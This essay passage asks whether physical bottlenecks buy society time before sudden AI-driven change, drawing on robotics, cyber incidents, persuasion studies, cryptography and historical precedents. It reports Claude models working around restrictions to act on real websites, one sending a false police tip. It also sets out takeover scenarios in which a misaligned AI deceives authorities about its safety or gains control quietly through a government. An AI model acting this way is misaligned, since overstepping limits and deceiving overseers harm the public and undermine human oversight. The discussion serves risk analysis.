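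### Customers' years of adjustment

Even a good robot takes time to fit into a workplace. Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026) reports on an industry panel held in January 2026. Robert Playter, then chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said there that customers typically need two to three years to adapt their operations and get used to robots working beside people. His company planned to deploy its humanoid in 2028. Mikell Taylor, who leads robotics strategy at General Motors, said that workers quickly lose trust in a machine that moves erratically.

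The most ambitious warehouse plan of late 2026 is also cautious. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO will begin expanded trials in 2027 and may deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years if they meet safety and productivity targets. That is very few for a global company. But if GXO finds them profitable, Brooks's forecast that this would take more than ten years will have been wrong.

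Two or three years of adjustment delays each customer, but it doesn't necessarily slow the growth that follows, because thousands of firms can adjust at the same time. Most of the adjustment is needed because the robots work among people. A new factory with no human workers wouldn't need barriers, training sessions or workers' trust, and it could use arms on rails or wheels instead of legs. Brooks himself expects that in fifteen years many of the robots called "humanoids" will have wheels.

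People still have to build the factories that make robots, and building sites have most of the features that robots handle badly. A site changes every day, nobody can arrange it around the machine, and the work ranges from heavy lifting to threading cables through walls. Firms could reduce the work on site by making more of each building in a factory. But until robots can do the remaining site work, the supply of builders and electricians will limit how fast an economy can add robot factories, even if robots do other tasks well.

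## Sudden change that needs no new machines

A shortage of robots, electricians or chip plants delays only the changes that require building something. The world already has power grids, payment systems, aircraft, laboratories, armies and billions of people with phones. Anyone who can redirect them could cause sudden change without building a new factory, so these shortages offer little protection.

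Most of the sudden changes that people fear AI could cause without new machines are harmful. This fits Jones's warning that weak links may bring on AI's risks sooner even as they slow its benefits. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Because building something requires every essential link to work, breaking one link can stop the whole process.

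### Building and breaking

The weak-link model shows roughly how large this asymmetry is. In the earlier example of two equally large essential tasks, unlimited progress on one only doubled total output, but losing 90% of that task's output would cut the total by 82%.

Probability also favours the attacker. A system with 100 essential parts, each of which withstands an attack 99% of the time, survives an attack on all of them only 37% of the time. The attacker can choose where to try, and can often try again. Narayanan expects unreliability to stop firms from handing work to AI, but it hinders an attacker much less, because one success can be enough even if most attempts fail.

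Engineers usually respond by duplicating parts. If every part has a backup that fails independently, an attack defeats both the part and its backup only once in 10,000 tries, and the 100-part system survives 99% of the time. But two pumps that run the same program have the same flaws, so the second adds little protection against an attack on the software.

The simple model also leaves out repairs and detours. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal, which carries about 12% of world trade, and blocked it for six days. Hundreds of ships waited and others sailed around Africa, but world trade soon recovered. Damage has a lasting effect on the world only if it spreads faster than people can repair it or hits something they can't quickly replace.

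### Software that runs physical systems

A software failure can spread much faster than people can repair it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But many of the computers could no longer start properly, so technicians had to fix them by hand, one at a time, and some customers took days to recover.

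Old-fashioned equipment can speed recovery. In December 2015, attackers took over the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours by working the switches by hand. A grid that had replaced its crews and hand switches with remote controls could not have been restored this way.

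Neither event needed capable AI. AI could make such events faster and more numerous by finding flaws that people have missed and working on many targets at once. It can also act on real systems without being asked. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

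In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and the tip ended up in spam. The small amount of harm is only mildly reassuring, because the models were not trying to cause any. It is more worrying that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called unacceptable. The buffer argument depends on people noticing a problem in time to respond, and here the developer was slow to notice what its own model had done.

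### Markets and the five-second pause

Machines already trade in financial markets faster than people can follow. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 600 points in five minutes. At its lowest, it was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000.

The staff of the two main US market regulators traced the crash to a mutual fund company that was using a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows share prices. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices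 steadied, and the index regained most of the 600 points within about twenty minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators then introduced more of these pauses, known as circuit breakers. They now stop trading in a single share when its price moves too far too quickly, and in the whole US stock market when the main index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The market-wide breakers halted trading four times in March 2020. The single-share breakers worked less well in August 2015, when nearly 1,300 pauses in one day made it harder to value many investment funds.

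A circuit breaker works without anyone knowing why prices are falling, which would be useful if the cause were an unfamiliar AI. But markets are unusually easy to protect this way. An exchange can stop for fifteen minutes without much harm, which a power grid can't, and it can cancel trades afterwards, whereas an explosion can't be undone. Markets also have one number that everyone watches. It is much less clear what should trigger a pause in other settings, such as the work of a million AI agents in different companies.

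### Persuasion and paid help

An AI without a body could also persuade people to act for it, and current AI is very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

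The AI was more persuasive than human debaters mostly because it wrote more, and faster. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

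The AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants in the last experiment could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

These effects faded, however. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants also had reason to stay in the conversation, because they had agreed to it and were being paid.

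In ordinary use, AI persuasion seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. But people can refuse such conversations, so Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign of superhuman persuasion in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology.

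This is good evidence against AI suddenly changing what a whole country thinks, but weaker evidence against an AI carrying out a plan that needs only a few people, especially if it can pay them. People already work for clients they have never met, and an AI that might raise factory output by directing workers could also direct people for other purposes.

Looking for such people is risky, though. Suppose one person in a thousand would accept a suspicious job without asking questions. Someone who asked 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if one in a hundred would report the request, the same search would produce about thirty reports. An AI could reduce the risk by choosing people carefully or by making each job look innocent, but the persuasion experiments tested neither method.

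### Existing vehicles, laboratories and weapons

Physical stock takes decades to replace, but people can change how they use it in hours. On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers used four airliners as weapons without manufacturing anything. The same morning, air traffic controllers ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and cleared US airspace of civilian flights in under three hours.

The asymmetry between building and breaking may be greatest in biology. A dangerous pathogen multiplies by itself, so it needs no factory, but a vaccine against it needs trials, production and people to give the injections. Still, causing an outbreak takes laboratory skill, materials and suppliers who don't ask questions, as well as knowledge. AI can provide the knowledge more easily than the rest, so how much it helps depends on how many people lack only the knowledge.

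In the military, the main delay is often a human decision. Nuclear missiles are already in place and can reach another continent in about half an hour. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A government that let AI make such judgements would remove a safeguard without building any new weapons.

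### A trusted assumption that fell in a day

Computer security depends on beliefs about which mathematical problems are hard. AI recently overturned one of the best-known such beliefs, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem that gives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and asks whether any combination of values satisfies them all. A hundred variables have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ combinations. Researchers knew ways to avoid trying them all, but even the best needed about 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables in the worst case. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c above 1.

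An OpenAI model found a refutation of a mathematical hypothesis on 16 October 2026, and a day later the proof was in a form that a computer could check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). A model at Anthropic found a nearly identical proof on the same day. Aaronson (2026) reports that the new method takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. Because √log n keeps growing, though very slowly, this eventually becomes smaller than cⁿ as n grows, for any fixed c above 1.

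The effect on theory was immediate. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers had assumed the hypothesis. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist in Santa Barbara, said about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. A paper that assumes the hypothesis typically proves that if 3-SAT takes exponential time, then some other problem is hard too. The proof is still correct, but it no longer gives any reason to think the other problem is hard, though the problem may still be hard.

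The new formula had almost no practical effect. Taken at face value, it gives fewer steps than the old one only above about a million variables. At that size, the number of steps has more than 100,000 digits, so no computer could use either method.

The refutation also broke no deployed encryption. RSA, which protects much of the internet, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. For decades, mathematicians have had factoring methods that run faster than exponential time, and engineers allow for them by using longer keys. The hypothesis also concerned the hardest cases of a problem, whereas encryption depends on the difficulty of the cases people actually use. Impagliazzo said in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result did not threaten security but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption. In the French version, *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée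 par une IA ?*, he also warned that later work might make data encrypted years ago readable.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 30 November, about a month after the companies announced the refutation, Anthropic published an AI-generated quantum method for attacking the mathematics behind two of the new US standards for post-quantum encryption. Governments are replacing RSA and similar systems with this encryption, which should withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. The attack would need a machine containing more atoms than the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). A panel of 21 cryptographers found that, at the key sizes in the standards, the method takes far more computing than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces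 Case for Post-Quantum Migration*).

Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It called AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

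It isn't clear what prompted the warning. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes it to unpublished discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic. The government has not identified the discoveries it had in mind, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. By early December, nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of a current cryptographic standard.

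Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond* that much of the alarm was unnecessary, because a mathematical breakthrough often doesn't break any real system and cryptographers design their systems to be replaceable. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, because the world is still choosing its new standards. Green made an exception for AI that undermines all the hard problems at once.

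How quickly people could replace a broken cryptographic system depends on where it is used. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, says that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already uses post-quantum encryption. But some devices contain security features that owners can't update, so the NSA tells agencies to plan for new hardware (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*). US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest.

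If an AI found a practical way to break current encryption next year, many websites could switch to a new method within weeks, while some physical equipment would stay exposed for years. Switching would not protect encrypted secrets that someone had already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later.

### The point of no return

The damage from even a successful attack on a bank or a power grid would probably be temporary. Daniel Kokotajlo worries more about a permanent loss of control. He defines the "point of no return" as the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and argues that it could come before economic output rises at all.

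AI's growing abilities would both speed up the world economy and allow AI to take control, each after some delay, but Kokotajlo sees no reason why the two should happen together. Speeding up the economy requires AI that is cheaper than workers, along with new products and factories. Taking control might require much less. He gives the example of a system that costs a million dollars a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. No firm would pay $365 million a year to replace a clerk, but a government could easily afford that for good strategic advice.

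An AI whose safety training had failed might be able to gain time without openly taking part in politics, by persuading the authorities that the training had worked. Kokotajlo expects many respected people to believe that it worked already, so the AI would only have to support them. Persuading a few people of something they already lean towards is much easier than what Kalla's chatbot had to do.

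Kokotajlo also cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. This shows that control can change hands well before growth accelerates, and that someone tracking only output would miss the change. The precedent is less useful as a guide to speed, because the process took two centuries and relied on ships, forts, local allies and epidemics. Kokotajlo says that his arguments are not conclusive and that output may well rise first.

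### What lasting control would need

Any AI that took control would still need data centres, which depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts. Chips eventually fail, and the few plants that make the best ones need thousands of skilled staff. On the evidence from 2026, robots can't do most of this work. An AI that wrecked human industry before it had machines to do the same work would soon lose its own power supply.

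This is a strong argument against a sudden attack on everyone, but it is less convincing against a quiet takeover. Rulers also depend on other people's work, yet a military coup can replace them in a day while the same staff keep the power stations running. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Workers can withdraw their labour only if they know whom they are serving and can act together. An AI that worked through a government or a company might give them no obvious reason to stop working, and it could build its own physical base in the meantime.

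Defenders will have AI too. A model that finds a flaw in a program can often help fix it, and the program's owner can give it the source code, which an attacker may not have. Anthropic shared its encryption results with outside cryptographers and the US government before it published them. AI helps defenders only if they get the tools early enough and install the repairs. It is also much more useful against human attackers than against an AI with its own aims, since a defence that relied on copies of the same AI might fail when people needed it.

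People can prepare without knowing which attack will come. Hand-operated switches, spare transformers and trading pauses limit the damage even when nobody predicted the cause. Most of these measures take time to install, and they are easy to postpone when people assume that change will be slow. Equipment that agencies buy today without post-quantum protection may stay vulnerable until somebody pays to replace it.

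## How sudden past changes were and how much warning they gave

Backups and hand-operated switches help only if people install them before a sudden change, so it matters how much warning they get. Researchers have measured how often technologies jumped ahead of their trends, and for a few past upheavals we know roughly how long people had between the first clear sign and when their lives changed.

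### Jumps in technology trends

The most systematic search for jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It examined 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of Atlantic crossings, and measured each jump by how many years earlier the progress came than the previous trend predicted. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a machine that reaches 800 today makes a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

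The researchers called a discontinuity large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if the new point clearly broke from a well-established trend. They found 39 large discontinuities. Fourteen of these were also robust, and they came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one of the 14. But the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies. A separate review, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, counted 12 of 50 technologies as big discontinuities, though some readers disputed its method.

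Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists four features that may explain it. The weapons used a newly discovered physical process, governments spent enormous sums, and scientists did not realise that a bomb was possible until it was already worth attempting on a huge scale. The fourth is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, which helps to explain why nuclear weapons are an exception to Christiano's rule that a somewhat worse version comes first.

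Thresholds explain some of the other jumps too. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster every few years, but the Atlantic record didn't show this because none could fly the 1,600 miles until 1919, when one crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missile in 1957.

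Many of the jumps had very little effect. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The first transatlantic telegraph, also from 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than 1,400 words.

In AI Impacts' data, 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as its size or height, contained a large discontinuity, but none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job contained one. The best chess programs never gained even ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018, and penicillin caused no jump that large in the decline of US deaths from syphilis. The samples are small, but they support the assumption that change is slow better than the headline figure of 12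 trends in 38 does. Most of the trends also record the best single example, such as the largest ship, so a jump in one doesn't mean that the products in general use changed as suddenly.

### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history offers a much more dramatic precedent. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He describes the economy as passing through three modes, each with its own steady growth rate, and adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

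| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

If another mode arrived that was faster by one of these factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. For example, a doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

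The precision is misleading, because Hanson also fitted a simpler model that matches the history almost as well, and the next doubling times it gives range from under three weeks to four years. That model adds the modes together and splits the industrial era into two steps, and its average error is 1.8% instead of 1.7%. The 6.3-year doubling time has not been observed either. In Hanson's preferred model, the industrial mode becomes dominant around 2020, and growth should be speeding up towards that rate. But *Hyperbolic growth* lists world output as doubling in 15 years up to 1975, then in 20 years, and more slowly since.

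The more basic objection is that a handful of transitions is very little evidence. One of Hanson's three ratios compares brains with economies, and the early data are extremely poor. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced one widely used set of estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a one-off. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, another researcher who has modelled the same history points out that, by Hanson's logic, the growth mode after next could arrive within days of the next one and double the economy in seconds. The commenter also thinks it quite possible that all the accelerations have already happened.

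Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* replies that growth rates have risen greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another rise. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than a forecast that the economy will double in weeks. In the abstract of a later version of his paper, Hanson himself writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster growth mode.

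Hanson's simulation of the next transition illustrates how little warning growth figures might give. In the first year with a noticeable effect, the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value, so growth of 3% would become about 3.2%. Statisticians often revise growth figures by more than that. Within six years, the simulated economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Earlier transitions were far more gradual. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the shift to farming took a few millennia and the shift to industry a few centuries.

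### From first sign to changed lives

Three more recent cases show what actually took the time.

**Fission to the bomb, 1938 to 1945.** Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within weeks physicists around the world knew that this released energy. For the next three years, the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge. Nobody was sure whether a bomb would need kilograms of material or tonnes, so governments hesitated to spend much. The United States committed to full-scale production in 1942, and after that the main obstacle was making enough uranium and plutonium. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that made them, and only about 4% to the laboratory that designed the bombs. The engineers trusted their uranium design enough to use it without a full test, but they had to wait for enough uranium to build it.

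The process took six years and eight months. Physicists had that time to think about the consequences, but the public had none because the work was secret. The change was instantaneous for the people of Hiroshima, while daily life in most other places went on much as before.

**American war production, 1940 to 1944.** When Germany overran France in the spring of 1940, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft that year and about 96,000 in 1944. This sixteenfold increase, equivalent to doubling every year for four years, was in a complicated physical product and was achieved without robots. Total US output rose by only about three-quarters over the same period, because much of the growth in aircraft production came from moving workers and factories out of other industries. The country also started with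 millions of unemployed workers it could put to work.

The first obstacle to converting the US car industry to war production was making the collective decision to do it. Carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941, while Europe was at war, and the government stopped them only in February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. After that, the physical work of building factories and equipment limited the speed. Ford began work on its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, finished the plant's first aircraft in the autumn of 1942, and reached its target of one an hour in 1944.

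On 23 January 2020, China closed off Wuhan to contain the new coronavirus. In *When the music stops*, Littlejohn recalls reading the news in a hospital room that day and feeling sure that the virus would affect everyone's life. Eight weeks later, California ordered its residents to stay at home. By April, schools had closed for more than a billion pupils, and US unemployment had risen from under 4% to nearly 15%.

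Almost none of this required new buildings or equipment. Office staff worked from home using laptops and internet connections they already had. Collective decisions determined when daily life changed, and governments facing the same virus acted weeks apart.

Design took up only a tiny part of the wait for Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, while trials and production took most of the following eleven months. That was still very quick, since the fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Urgency and money shortened the wait a great deal.

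| Case | First clear sign | Change in daily life | Time between | What set the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomb | December 1938 | August 1945, for those attacked | 6 years 8 months | Knowledge, then matter |
| War production | Spring 1940 | Early 1942, when car production stopped | Under 2 years | Decision, then matter |
| The pandemic | January 2020 | March 2020 | 8 weeks | Collective decision |

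The two slower cases somewhat support the idea of a physical buffer of several years. They also suggest that a determined government can double output in a chosen industry every year, which makes Binder's growth rates less strange. The pandemic shows that social life has no such buffer.

### The comparison with February 2020

Several writers in 2026 compared the present to the weeks before the Covid lockdowns. The best-known comparison was *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, recalled that Covid had changed the whole world within about three weeks, and wrote that AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. His evidence came mostly from his own work. He described a program he wanted to an AI, left for four hours, and came back to find it finished.

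Shumer's comparison with 2020 is more dramatic than his forecast. He cites predictions of one to five years for most office work, admits that the effects will take time to spread through the economy, and says that robots are "not quite there yet". His advice to save money and be careful with debt is reasonable on that timescale, but a change over five years gives people far more time to respond than they had in 2020.

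Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, add that AI is a tool that people direct, so it makes no sense to hide from it as people would from an epidemic. Both points are good answers to a forecast about adoption, but they are less convincing about an AI-assisted cyberattack or an AI that escapes control, because neither would need institutional approval.

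The comparison with 2020 is also limited because most of the sudden change that year consisted of stopping things. A government can close every school in a day, but it can't open a new kind of school that quickly. If AI made people redesign their work, they would have to start something new, which took factory owners decades with electricity. A closer parallel to 2020 would be an emergency in which people had to shut down systems they no longer trusted.

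The comparison works best on warning. Friedman writes in *It's Time to Cry Wolf Over AI* that Covid and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both involved a "failure of imagination", because officials who had prepared in theory didn't believe the event would happen. People who dismissed the news from Wuhan were relying on a rule that had worked for every other outbreak in their adult lives. These cases are a reason to take early signs seriously, but we can't use them to tell whether a particular sign is early or false.

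### Whether institutions would use the time

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions could not keep up with a century of technological change squeezed into a decade. They imagine a faster Cuban Missile Crisis in which President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that those involved would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

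MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help, but they don't think people can leave every problem to them. Some problems will arrive before trustworthy superintelligence does, and some solutions are possible only beforehand. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will have it. They therefore want governments to start working now on rules for new areas, and to remove obstacles that would stop officials from using good AI tools.

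In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, along with policies that reduce uncertainty. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is also easier to justify if no disaster comes.

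Both sides think that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow AI's effects too, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the technology to outpace the institutions. Each view is probably right in some areas. Regulators can hold back a new treatment, but an AI company doing research on its own computers, or an army testing a weapon, needs permission from far fewer people.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, a little over three years later. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. At that pace, a physical buffer of four years would allow time for about one such law. If the number of capable robots doubled every year, it would grow about tenfold in the time the Act took.

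Political attention can move much faster. On 8 September 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon posted a warning about AI. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress, according to The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026). Within ten days, the White House had announced that AI executives would attend a state dinner for China's president. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed that month to hold talks on AI. When the presidents met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. A national debate had started within days of Coxon's warning, but nearly three months later there was still little information about how the guardrails would work.

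The pandemic offers better evidence for resilience. After South Korea handled an outbreak of a related virus badly in 2015, it changed its laws so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. Its officials met test makers in late January 2020 and approved the first test about a week later. The United States had the same warning but lost several weeks to a faulty test and slow approvals. A few weeks were enough for a government that had prepared, which suggests that a buffer of a few years is long enough to be useful, but mainly for countries that prepare before it begins.

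### Signs of a shrinking buffer

Some measurements would show the physical buffer getting shorter before most people felt it. The thresholds in this table are rough judgements.

| Sign | Ordinary reading | Reading that suggests a shrinking buffer | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doubling time | About eight years for factory robots | Under two years for robots that work unsupervised | Sales to laboratories |
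| Machine-tool output | Follows the business cycle | Growth above 50% a year for several years | Rearmament |
| Power-plant construction | Years from order to operation | Total capacity on course to double within a few years | Orders that buyers later cancel |
| Factory build time | One to two years | Under six months for ordinary factories | A single showcase project |
| Experiments run without people | A minority, mostly routine tests | Most experiments in a field such as materials science | More tests of the same simple kind |

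Machine-tool output may give the earliest warning, because many new factories can't be equipped until the machines for them are built. US machine-tool output rose about sixfold between 1939 and 1942 and then fell, while aircraft production kept rising until 1944. Anyone who followed machine-tool output could have foreseen the increase in aircraft production about two years ahead.

The last sign is the hardest to follow because no official statistic tracks it. For a digital counterpart, *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman 2026) reports that AI led 1% of Anthropic's own AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26% in August. These tasks take place on computers, so the rise doesn't show that laboratories are speeding up. A similar rise in chemistry or biology would be much stronger evidence, because machines would then be taking over the experiments that now leave scientists with growing backlogs.

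None of these signs would warn of a cyberattack or a quiet takeover, which need no new factories. The signs would also give less notice as construction got faster. A surge in orders for power plants is a useful warning today because the plants take years to build. If robots could build one in six months, the same surge would give only six months' notice.

Governments could save some of that time by deciding in advance what each reading should trigger, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. For example, they could agree now that if the number of unsupervised robots doubles within a year, inspectors will get access to robot factories and an emergency retraining budget will take effect. Without such agreements, they may spend much of the buffer arguing about whether the reading is real.
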